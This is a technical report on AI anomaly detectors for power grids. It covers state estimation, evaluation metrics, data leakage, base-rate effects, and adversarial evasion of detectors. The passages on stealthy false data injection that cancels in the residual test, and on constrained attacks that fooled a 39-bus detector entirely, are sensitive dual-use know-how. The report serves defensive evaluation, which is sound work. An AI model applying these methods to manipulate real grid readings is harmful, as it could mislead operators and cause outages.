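# Detection accuracy and adversarial safety in AI anomaly detection for power grids

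## How power grids are monitored and where learned detectors fit

Anomaly detection in a power grid means automatically searching grid data for signs of trouble, such as a failing transformer, a line fault, a broken sensor, or an intruder falsifying readings. Grid companies have long done this with fixed limits and statistical tests. Researchers have added learned detectors, models fitted to grid data that raise an alarm when new data look abnormal or malicious. Such a detector needs detection accuracy, meaning it catches real anomalies without overwhelming staff with false alarms. It also needs adversarial safety, which is how well it limits the harm done by an attacker who adapts to it. Whether one detector can fully achieve both is an open question. Judging the evidence requires knowing what the data are and what the older tests catch and miss.

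### From the meter to the control room

A transmission grid joins power plants to towns through high-voltage lines that meet at buses, the common connection points inside substations. Meters measure the voltage at each bus, the power entering or leaving it, and the power flowing along each line. A remote terminal unit in the substation collects these readings, converts them to digital form and sends them to the control centre. There, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system stores and displays them, and sends the operators' commands back to the equipment. SCADA readings typically arrive every few seconds.

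Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are much faster, reporting voltage and current many times a second. Each time-stamped report gives these as phasors, which describe the size of the alternating wave and its position in the cycle. Because the time stamps share one clock, software can line up reports from distant substations and show a disturbance as it spreads. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid*, Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues (2024) describe this wide-area monitoring as a source of early warning that gives operators time to act before a local problem becomes a large outage.

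Raw readings are of limited use to an operator because some are missing, some are wrong and all are a little noisy. A calculation called state estimation first turns them into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. Contingency analysis software then uses this estimate to simulate the loss of a line or a generator. A flow chart by Kundur in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows how the response depends on the result. If the grid is within its limits and would survive such a loss, nobody needs to intervene. If it is within its limits but would not survive, the operator takes preventive action, such as raising one power plant's output and lowering another's. If the grid is already outside its limits, it needs emergency control, and if customers have lost power, it needs restoration.

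All these decisions depend on the estimate, so an attacker who can distort it can lead operators to take the wrong action or none at all. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on the Ukrainian grid showed that a purely digital intrusion can cause large outages.

### State estimation and the residual test

The simplest version of state estimation is linear. Engineers call it the DC model; it considers only real power and approximates the true, nonlinear equations of the grid. It reads

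z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables (in this model, the voltage angles at the buses), and e is the list of measurement errors. H is an m-by-n matrix that gives the error-free meter readings for any state. It is determined by the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Checking the readings is possible because there are more of them than unknowns. One simulation of a standard 14-bus test grid, using the full nonlinear equations, estimates 27 unknowns from 72 readings.

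The estimate, written x̂, is the state that fits the readings best by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to the more precise meters. Multiplying x̂ by H yields the readings that the meters ought to have given if the estimate were right, and the difference z − Hx̂ is the residual. The residual test raises an alarm when the size of this difference exceeds a threshold τ:

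‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

If the errors are normally distributed, the squared residual, scaled by the meters' variances, follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore choose τ to give the false-alarm probability they will accept, such as 1%.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the flow on one line and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The estimate is their average, 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1. Now the third meter breaks and reads 129. The estimate rises to 110 and the residuals become −10, −9 and 19. The alarm goes off because the test measures only how much the readings disagree with one another, and they now disagree widely.

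Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can shift the state estimate without changing the residual. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings z, where c is any non-zero shift in the state, the least-squares estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c). The Hc terms cancel, leaving z − Hx̂, the residual of the unaltered readings.

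In the three-meter case, this amounts to adding 30 to every reading. The estimate becomes 130 and the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1, so the operator sees a figure that looks reliable but is wrong by 30%. Researchers call this kind of attack, in which the falsified readings agree with the grid model, stealthy false data injection. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) computed a residual of about 0.0039 on the 14-bus grid both with and without the attack. The two values differed by roughly 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

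The result assumes that the attacker knows the configuration of the grid, which is hard to obtain, and can alter readings before the estimator uses them. Liu and colleagues themselves call these strong requirements. The result also assumes a linear model. Many control centres run an estimator on the full nonlinear (AC) equations, and an injection designed for the linear model will in general show up in the AC residual. But an attacker who knows the AC equations can choose readings that match some other valid state of the grid, and Hoque and colleagues show that no residual test on a single snapshot can flag those readings.

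### Why researchers turned to learned detectors

Readings that fit the grid equations at one instant may still be abnormal. They may be inconsistent with the readings from a minute earlier, or they may describe a pattern of loads that this grid has never had on a winter morning. Traffic on the control network may show that someone has broken into a substation device. The residual test uses none of this information, but a model fitted to past data can, which is the main security argument for learned detectors.

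A learned detector can only find what is present in the data it reads, whichever model it uses. If an intruder changes a value inside a message, a detector that reads only the message's header (sender, length, type) cannot detect the change. Hoque and colleagues compared three views of the data on the 14-bus grid, and stealthy injection went undetected in all of them. They had more success with tests that followed the estimated state over time or compared it with the grid's normal operating states.

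The other reason was the volume of PMU data, which is too great for people to watch and awkward for fixed rules. Cali, Catak and Halden (2024), in *Trustworthy cyber-physical power systems using AI*, note that detection methods with fixed parameters need a great deal of tuning on PMU data and still do not give the best results. They attribute the rapid growth of machine learning in this area to that difficulty. They cite an early comparison, from 2018, of four methods on PMU data, in which recall, the share of real anomalies that a detector flags, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. Many of the anomalies in this line of work are voltage sags and equipment faults rather than attacks. Researchers use the same kinds of model to detect both, which is convenient for them but confuses readers of their results, because attackers, unlike faults, try to avoid detection.

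### Three kinds of learned detector

**Classifiers** learn from labelled examples. The detector of Hoque and colleagues is typical. It cuts the data into half-second windows and describes each with 34 numbers. Of these, 22 come from physical measurements, such as the mean and spread of frequency, voltages and currents, and 12 come from network traffic, such as the count and length of packets. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the window as normal operation or one of five attacks. The share of votes for the attack classes can serve as an anomaly score.

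The classifier's weak point is its dependence on labelled data. The dataset has only 1,529 windows, from recordings that each cover only minutes, and real grid attacks are too rare to supply many more. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, lists the scarcity of labelled incident data among the documented drawbacks of methods that industry has adopted from office computing. A classifier may also do poorly on an attack unlike any in its training set.

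**Forecasters** predict the next value from recent ones and use the size of the prediction error as the score, so they need no labelled attacks. A simple example from the same 14-bus work extends the recent trend of a voltage angle one step ahead, divides the prediction error by its usual size, and keeps a running total so that it can detect a run of small errors in one direction as well as a single large error. Neural networks with a memory of past inputs forecast more complicated signals.

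**Autoencoders** are neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Engineers train them on normal data only, so they rebuild normal windows of data well and strange ones badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the Texas grid, explains that an autoencoder captures the grid's typical behaviour, so that departures from it, such as an unusual voltage fluctuation, stand out.

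Forecasting and reconstruction errors are closely related, and *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) groups both under prediction-based methods. It also describes other detectors, such as those that measure the distance from a new window to its nearest neighbours in past data.

A learned detector outputs a score and, like the residual test, raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The residual test's threshold follows from the known noise of the meters. For a learned detector, engineers usually run the model on normal data and pick a threshold that only a small share of windows exceed. That share is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. The threshold in use, together with the recall and false-alarm rate it gives, is the detector's operating point.

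Even a 5% false-alarm rate would disturb the control room about once every ten seconds if a detector scored every half-second window. The French power producer EDF limits alerts by ranking cases. Its system, TAMIS, scores each day's production forecasts against three years of history and sends experts a short daily report with only the highest-ranked cases. Vautier and colleagues chose this design to prevent alert fatigue. A daily report suits checks of the next day's plans but would arrive too late for an attack that unfolds in seconds.

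### Evasion and poisoning

A learned detector gives attackers a new target. Cali and colleagues name two forms of attack, evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters the data that a trained detector reads, without changing the detector, so that it misses an anomaly or raises a false alarm. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so that the model is already faulty when it goes into service. Most grid experiments concern evasion, and the rest of this report mainly does too.

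Stealthy false data injection gets past the residual test with false measurements that are consistent with the physics of the grid, whereas evasion gets past a learned model by exploiting its boundary between normal and abnormal data. If a control centre uses both checks, an attacker has to get past both at once, which is harder than getting past either alone.

In an early study, *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) trained a small neural network to sort voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance. The network labelled 97.5% of ordinary test signals correctly, but accuracy fell to 67.5% when an attacker with no access to the network made small changes to 40% of the points in each signal. Even smaller changes caused the network to label some disturbances as normal, although a technician would still recognise them. The dataset was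 small and synthetic-looking by today's standards, with 200 signals in each class, and letting the attacker change any point was generous. The experiment still showed that high accuracy on ordinary data does not guarantee accuracy under attack. Such figures depend heavily on the perturbation budget, which is the size of the changes an experiment permits.

### How far grid operators use learned detectors

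Grid operators use learned detectors much less than the research literature might suggest, at least for live grid measurements. In August 2025, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning. The first was forecasting, with one tool for the charge of batteries and another for large flexible loads. The second was finding anomalies in market prices, but that tool was still in development. ERCOT was using a set of rules for the task, and some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The two applications closest to the detectors described above, spotting telemetry that does not match its source and tracing the origin of oscillations, appeared only in a table of potential uses.

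*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory a month later, similarly reports that many control centres already run analytics on PMU data to detect oscillations and other events, while machine learning that flags anomalies automatically is still "being explored". Utilities have made more progress in adopting learned models for problems with ageing equipment, where there is no adversary. Entergy Louisiana, a utility, uses smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are about to fail, and the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

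Surveys of the wider industry fit this division. The trade outlet Enlit reports that the International Energy Agency, drawing on input from utilities, lists fault detection among the uses of AI already in place. The agency has also found deployment across the energy industry slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The companies it surveyed blamed, among other things, a lack of digital skills, fragmented data systems and worries about cybersecurity. ERCOT lists more specific obstacles: incomplete historical data scattered over separate systems, few staff trained in machine learning, and critical-infrastructure rules that make cloud computing hard to use. For protection systems, which disconnect faulty equipment within fractions of a second, *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System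 Protection* (2025) still calls for pilot projects with utilities as a step from academic models to operational use.

EDF's more recent system shows what an operator may require in practice. It has to run on ordinary processors, handle missing values and give experts a reason for each alarm, which ruled out many deep-learning methods. However, it checks forecasts rather than readings from the field.

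This evidence is incomplete. The Texas and Idaho documents are a year old, and utilities have little reason to publicize their security tools. Many smaller utilities buy products with a model already built in, so they can end up using a learned detector without having decided to adopt one. Utility Dive reported that New York's utility regulator has ordered the state's utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses, which suggests that the regulator did not have one.

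Most operators have yet to choose a learned detector, and most of the figures available to guide them measure clean accuracy, which is a detector's performance on data that nobody has altered to fool it. Hoque and colleagues observe that researchers almost always evaluate grid detectors on clean data only, and that existing standards certify devices against corrupted data and electromagnetic interference but not against deliberate manipulation. Operators also need to know the attacked accuracy, which is the same measure when an attacker alters the data within stated limits. Cali and colleagues attacked their own PMU detectors and concluded that there is a trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy that needs investigation. Is the detector that scores best on clean data also the easiest to fool, and if so, what should an operator do?

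## What detection accuracy measures and how it is overstated

Researchers report clean accuracy with several metrics, and the same detector can look excellent by one and useless by another. Its score also depends on how they split the data into training and test sets. Any comparison of accuracy with adversarial safety needs figures that reflect how the detector would perform in a control room.

### The metrics

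The common metrics start from four counts. A true positive (TP) is an anomalous window that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a normal window that it wrongly flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it correctly leaves alone. From these:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all windows
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
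- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall depends only on the anomalies and the false-alarm rate only on the normal windows, so neither changes when anomalies become rarer, but accuracy, precision and F1 do. If a detector sorts windows into several classes, researchers often calculate F1 for each class and average the results. This average, called macro-F1, gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

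Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all windows labelled correctly, is the least informative of the five metrics when anomalies are rare. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on intrusion detection in industrial systems. In one of the most popular datasets, from a water-treatment testbed, attacks make up 12% of the data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate. High recall alone is just as easy to achieve, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Yet at least a fifth of the reviewed papers that reported recall gave no metric that reflects how well the detector handles normal data.

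Macro-F1 is harder to inflate in these ways, but it treats every confusion between classes alike. The random forest of Hoque and colleagues scored 0.96 on a random split of the data. Some of its errors confused ransomware with a reverse shell, a connection that gives an intruder remote control of a machine, but an operator would have received an alarm either way. More seriously, the forest labelled about 9% of normal half-second windows as attacks, which is roughly eleven false alarms a minute. Engineers could reduce that number by requiring more of the forest's trees to vote for an attack before it raises an alarm, but they could not tell from the macro-F1 how much recall would fall.

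Papers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false-alarm rate for every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal window, so random scoring would give about 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing models before choosing a threshold, but much of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no control-room operator would accept.

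Hoque and colleagues recommend that readers look first at the recall for each type of attack, the false-alarm rate at the chosen operating point, and the detection delay. An operator should also look at precision, calculated using the share of anomalies expected in service, because it gives the chance that an alarm is real.

### Detection delay

The metrics above score each window separately, but an attack can span many windows. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, or 20 half-minute windows. One detector flags only the first ten windows, and another flags only the last ten. Both have a recall of 50%, but the first raises an alarm after half a minute and the second after five and a half minutes. Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm.

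An evaluation has to report detection delay alongside the share of attacks detected, since a missed attack has no delay to measure. The length of the window also sets a minimum delay, because a detector that summarises two minutes of traffic at a time usually has to wait for the two minutes to end.

Scoring by window also gives long attacks too much influence. In the water-treatment data, a single attack accounts for 63% of all attack samples. Lamberts and colleagues found that one neural-network detector had poor recall mainly because it missed that attack, although it caught most of the others. A detector that caught only the long attack would have had 63% recall.

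Despite this, only 48 of the 609 papers measured detection delay, and about 90% of the metrics across all the papers ignored time. Newer metrics that reward timely alarms can also mislead. When Lamberts and colleagues tried one family of them, a detector that raised alarms at random got a better F1-type score than two published methods. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 earlier surveys, points out that a slow disturbance may begin before the dataset labels it an attack. An early warning then counts as a false alarm.

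### Rare attacks and the base rate

The table shows results for a hypothetical detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate that scores 2,880 consecutive half-minute windows a day. It compares the detector's results on a balanced test set with those it would have in service if one window in 100,000 were an attack, or about one every five weeks.

| | Test set: 1,000 attack and 1,000 normal windows | Service: 100,000 windows, one of them an attack |
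|---|---|---|
| Attack windows flagged | 950 | 0.95 on average |
| False alarms | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | about 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.97 | about 0.002 |

The detector raises about 29 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Its accuracy is still higher in deployment than in testing, because nearly all the windows are normal and it labels 99% of those correctly. Treating every window as normal, with no detector, would be 99.999% accurate.

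Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If p is the share of windows that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, precision depends mainly on how p compares with the false-alarm rate f. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would leave precision at about 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise precision almost tenfold, to about 0.9%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, or one false alarm every five weeks.

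People tend to overlook p when they judge a test, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office network producing a million log records a day and suffering two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If recall dropped to 70%, that share would fall only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the share would be about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve.

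The figure of one in 100,000 for the grid is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. Equipment faults and voltage disturbances are more common than attacks. If one window in 1,000 contained a disturbance worth knowing about (roughly three a day), about 9% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A detector that is nearly useless for finding attacks can therefore still be useful for finding faults at the same operating point.

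Engineers can also require two flagged windows in a row before an alarm sounds. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 29 a day to about one every three or four days. It would also add another half-minute of delay and cause some attacks to be missed. In practice the reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because an unusual load pattern that triggers one will probably still be there half a minute later.

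### Alarm fatigue

Operators who receive many false alarms stop paying attention to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this among computer security staff, so he turned to research on the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice among security specialists that the best time to get past an alarm system is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Poor precision is therefore a security weakness even if the attacker does nothing to the detector.

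The number of alarms also matters. According to an article by Emerson, which sells industrial control systems, the most one operator can handle under three standard guides to alarm management is an average of about 12 new alarms an hour. The detector in the example adds slightly more than one an hour, but it would add 72 with half-second windows.

The new alarms would add to existing ones. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017), a presentation from the Electric Power Research Institute, reported that alarms in transmission control centres had been growing in volume and complexity.

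Hoque and colleagues recorded real control traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to exchange data and commands with substations, and cut the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows. Their detector had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. That is far below 12 an hour, but they warn that it would still risk alarm fatigue and that a usable system would need a much lower rate. False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms if attacks were rarer than in their data, where 9% of windows were attacks. If one window in 100,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 2,400 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

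### Leakage and drift

Researchers normally test a detector on data that they kept out of its training. How they choose that data can change the score more than the choice of model does. Hoque and colleagues showed this by evaluating one random forest on the same 1,529 windows of paired network and physical data in four ways:

- **Shuffled testing.** They dealt the windows at random into five groups, trained on four and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The macro-F1 was 0.96.
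- **Time-blocked testing.** They did the same with five unbroken stretches of time. The macro-F1 was 0.93.
- **Rolling-origin testing.** They trained on everything before a cut-off and tested on the next 15% of the timeline, for eight successive cut-offs. The average was 0.88, with a range from 0.77 to 0.97.
- **A final hold-out.** They trained on the first 75% of each recording and tested once on the last 25%. The macro-F1 was 0.80.

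The drop from 0.96 to 0.93 comes from leakage between neighbouring windows. The grid changes little in half a second, so each window closely resembles the ones before and after it. Shuffling puts many of a test window's neighbours in the training set, so the model can label the window by recognising a near-copy. A detector in service lacks this advantage because the windows after the current one do not exist yet. The 0.03 drop is a rough estimate, since scores in the time-blocked test varied by about 0.06.

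Rolling-origin testing trains the model only on data from before the test period, whereas the training data in time-blocked testing can also include later data. Rolling-origin testing therefore also exposes drift, the change in the data over time as loads, equipment and network traffic change. The scores mostly fell at later cut-offs, where the forest had more data to learn from, which points to drift, although a smaller training set might explain part of the lower score. Each recording covers only minutes, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy a detector would lose between summer and winter.

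The other four kinds of model also did worse when the test always followed the training period.

| Model | Shuffled | Rolling-origin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-delay neural network | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Neural network on single windows | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

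The time-delay network reads each window together with the four before it. Two successive inputs therefore share four of their five windows, which makes near-copies even easier to recognise. The network had the best score in the shuffled test, and its score fell the most in the stricter one.

Leakage is a common problem in industrial security research. Kampourakis and colleagues criticise the repeated use of random splits on data in which neighbouring records are strongly correlated. They also describe subtler leakage, in which sliding windows may overlap the boundary between training and test data, or researchers may scale the data using statistics from the whole recording. Some researchers choose the alarm threshold on the test data, so the reported operating point already reflects knowledge of the attacks. Only seven of the 18 surveys in their review dealt fully with how studies split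 their data.

The size of the effect varies. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) made a similar comparison on general network traffic. When the test data came later than the training data, a random forest's recall for known attacks fell from 1.000 to 0.995, and a convolutional neural network's fell from 0.999 to 0.962. Both models' false-alarm rates rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. That is 60% more false alarms, which would matter more in a control room than the forest's small loss of recall.

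### One recording for each class

The data of Hoque and colleagues have another flaw, which testing in time order does not fix. Each class, including normal operation, comes from its own recording session, so a model can score well by learning which session a window belongs to, without learning anything about the attack. The forest relied most on the number of packets in a window and their total length, and both could easily reflect how busy the network was during the recording. All four tests take their training and test windows from the same sessions, so none can show whether a model has done this. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit.

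A better test would put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies attacks on internet-connected devices, trains on 80% of the recordings of each attack type and tests on the other 20%. This requires several recordings of each attack type, but the grid dataset has only one of each.

The grid dataset also contains an unusually easy attack. Stealthy false data injection is hard to find, but the injections in this dataset are not stealthy, as they raise the variation of the current within a window to about 11 standard deviations above normal. The forest identified every injection window in a random test split, and the perfect score for that class raises the macro-F1 for all six classes.

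### Which gains in accuracy are real

The time-delay network's lead came from shuffling the test data. It beat the forest by 0.03 in the shuffled comparison but trailed it by 0.01 when the data were kept in time order. The four non-linear models scored within 0.03 of one another. That difference is too small to justify choosing one over another on accuracy, because the forest's own score ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 depending on the test period.

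Their advantage over logistic regression is better supported. It was 0.07 to 0.10 in the rolling-origin test, so it does not depend on near-copies in the training data. But it might come partly from recognising recording sessions better, and it needs confirmation on data that mixes several classes in one session.

The evidence that combining network and physical data improves detection is weaker. The forest scored 0.96 with both, 0.85 with network data alone and 0.77 with physical data alone, but Hoque and colleagues made that comparison only with shuffled testing. The combination may well help, since some attacks leave traces in only one kind of data, but we don't know how much of the 0.11 improvement over network data alone would remain if the forest were tested in time order.

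These distinctions matter when judging whether more accurate detectors are easier to fool, because accuracy conflicts with adversarial safety only if the extra accuracy would persist in service. Suppose researchers attacked the time-delay network and the forest and found the network easier to fool. Using the scores from shuffled data, they would conclude that an operator had to choose between the more accurate detector and the safer one. But the network is no more accurate than the forest when the data are kept in time order, so the operator could choose the forest without losing accuracy.

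## What it means for a grid detector to be safe against an adversary

A detector's adversarial safety depends on what the attacker can do. A detector may withstand someone who controls three meters but fail against someone who controls thirty, so a claim of 90% accuracy under attack means little without a description of the attacks allowed.

### What a safety claim has to state

A safety claim has to include a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the limits on how the attacker may change the data. For example, *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study of learned detectors for power grids and water treatment, describes an attacker who wants false readings to pass as normal. The attacker doesn't have the operator's detector or its training data, but does have similar historical data. The attacker controls some of the sensors and can neither read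 nor change the rest. The altered readings must obey the physical laws that link the meters and be ready before the next sample is due.

Changing any of these conditions can change the result, and researchers do not always describe them the same way. Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box otherwise. Li and colleagues' white-box attacker also knows the readings from all the sensors, while their black-box attacker knows only those from the sensors it controls. Two black-box results from different papers may therefore involve attackers with very different knowledge.

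The safety claim also has to cover adaptive attackers, who adjust to the particular detector and defence in place. If engineers harden a detector against one attack and test it on the same one, they learn only how well it detects attackers who never change their method.

### Noise, faults and network security

A detector that tolerates random noise may still be easy to fool. Suppose it adds up 100 readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Random errors of 0.01 in each reading mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can change each reading by the same amount but choose the directions so that none of the changes cancel, which shifts the total by 1, ten times as much. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of readings. Neural networks often respond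 to small changes much like this weighted sum.

Reliability under faults is also separate from adversarial safety. Faults do not depend on the detector, so engineers can estimate how often they happen and add spare equipment. If two meters fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But an attacker who breaks into one meter can probably break into an identical one in the same way, and can pick the day on which it does the most damage.

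Ordinary network security, such as encryption and authentication, makes it harder for an attacker to alter readings. Adversarial safety concerns what happens once an attacker has altered them. Zibaeirad and colleagues consider conventional security measures essential but say they may not be enough against increasingly sophisticated attacks, and they warn that attacks on machine learning threaten the newer defences. The threat model used to test a detector should reflect the network security in place. If authentication reliably protects half the meters, a realistic test should let the attacker change only the other half.

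### Perturbation budgets and test attacks

To measure attacked accuracy, researchers usually set a perturbation budget and look for the most damaging change within it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review of attacks on learned models in power systems, write this worst case as a maximum. In slightly different symbols, it is

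max L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original data, y is the correct label, f is the detector and δ is the attacker's change. The loss L grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label. The budget ε limits the size of the change, which researchers can measure in several ways. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single reading, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the so-called 0-norm is the number of readings changed.

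Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is usually impractical, so researchers rely on standard test attacks. These use the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also works in steps, but starts from a random point near the original data and brings the result back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

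Each of these attacks finds a damaging change, though not necessarily the most damaging one, so a detector's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy and can make it look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks with many steps are more likely to succeed than those with one, so a good score against FGSM alone is weak evidence of safety. Random forests are harder to test because they have no useful gradient. Researchers have to search for damaging changes by trial and error or use another model's gradient, and a good score may only mean that the search was poor.

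An experiment by Niazazari and Livani shows how much the attacker's budget matters. They trained a neural network to distinguish line switching, capacitor switching and faults from voltage recordings of a simulated nine-bus grid, and it labelled 99.5% of ordinary test events correctly. The attacker had no access to this network and instead used a substitute trained on 150 events. Using FGSM with a budget ε of 0.07, on voltages scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker fooled the original network with 76% of the altered recordings. A larger ε fooled it more often but made the changes easier to notice.

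When the same researchers instead limited the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the 2-norm, fewer than 5% of the altered recordings succeeded. This does not show that the network resists such attacks, because the same ε allowed a much smaller attack under these norms. Each recording contains 2,040 values, so a 2-norm of 0.07 spread evenly over them changes each value by only about 0.0015. Readers cannot compare two values of ε without knowing the norm and the units.

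### Why image-style budgets fit a grid badly

Researchers developed these budgets for image recognition, where a slight change to every pixel leaves a picture that looks the same to a person. Pixels can vary independently, and the attacker normally has the whole image. Zhang and colleagues list several ways in which grid data differ:

- Physical laws tie the readings together, so a change to one of them may contradict the others.
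- Many grid quantities change gradually, so a sudden jump can look wrong even when it is small.
- The normal range of a reading depends on the season and on how the grid is running, so the same change may be trivial on one day and suspicious on another.
- The meters are far apart, and an attacker can rarely read or alter all of them.
- A large change to a single reading is small by the 0-norm and might go unnoticed in one pixel, but it can push a voltage or a power flow beyond its physical limits.

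A simple example from Li and colleagues shows how physical laws affect which attacks can be detected. Meter 1 is on a line that divides into two branches, with Meter 2 on one and Meter 3 on the other, so the current at Meter 1 must equal the sum of the currents at Meters 2 and 3. Suppose the meters read 100, 60 and 40 amperes, and the budget lets an attacker change each reading by up to 2%. Readings of 102, 58.8 and 39.2 stay within the budget, but Meter 1 shows 4 amperes more than the other two combined, which an ordinary consistency check could catch. Readings of 130, 90 and 40 are far outside the budget but satisfy the law exactly.

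The budget thus includes attacks that would fail and excludes some that might work. Changing ε cannot fix this, because ε controls the size of the permitted region and the problem is its shape. Small changes matter in image recognition because a person can see large ones. A control-room operator has fewer independent ways to check a reading of 130 amperes when all the nearby meters give consistent readings.

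### Feature-space attacks and feasible attacks

A feature-space attack changes a detector's input values, such as the average voltage in a window or the count of packets, whether or not a real grid could produce the altered values. A feasible attack uses only channels that the attacker could reach, and its altered data still obey the grid's physics. Hoque and colleagues report the two kinds of attack separately. Their most damaging feature-space attack cut the random forest's macro-F1 to 0.34, but they say an attacker could not feasibly manipulate a real grid this way.

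Feature-space results are still useful because they can bound the damage. A feature-space attacker may make any change within a budget, including every feasible attack within it, so if no such change can fool the detector, no feasible attack within that budget can either. The bound holds only if researchers have proved it or their search comes close to the true worst case, and it does not cover feasible attacks outside the budget, such as the reading of 130 amperes. A successful feature-space attack also does not show that a real attacker could do the same.

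Li and colleagues wrote the grid's physics and the attacker's limited access into the worst-case formula. They call the approach constrained adversarial machine learning, or ConAML. In their notation M is the list of readings, Y is its correct label and Δ is the change. C stands for the meters that the attacker controls and U for the others. The problem becomes

max L(f(M + Δ), Y) subject to ΦΔ_C = 0 and Δ_U = 0

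The matrix Φ contains the linear physical laws that link the controlled meters, and the condition Δ_U = 0 keeps all other readings unchanged. For the divided line, Φ is the single row (1, −1, −1), so any change at Meter 1 must equal the sum of the changes at Meters 2 and 3. The formula has no ε to limit the size of a change, so a large change is acceptable if it obeys the physics.

They tested a neural network on a simulated 39-bus grid, where it used the flows on 46 lines to distinguish normal readings from false data injection. Its clean accuracy was 98.3%. They then let an attacker who knew the detector and all the readings alter 10, 13 or 15 of them. The detector caught none of the false readings in all three cases. The residual test would have missed them too, because the changes fitted the linear grid model.

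The physical constraints reduced what the attacker could do. Li and colleagues used the 2-norm to measure how much false data got past the detector. Compared with an unconstrained attacker, the amount was 38% smaller with 10 altered readings, 41% smaller with 13 and 12% smaller with 15. The time limit did little to help the defender, because the calculation took less than a tenth of a second and SCADA readings are a few seconds apart.

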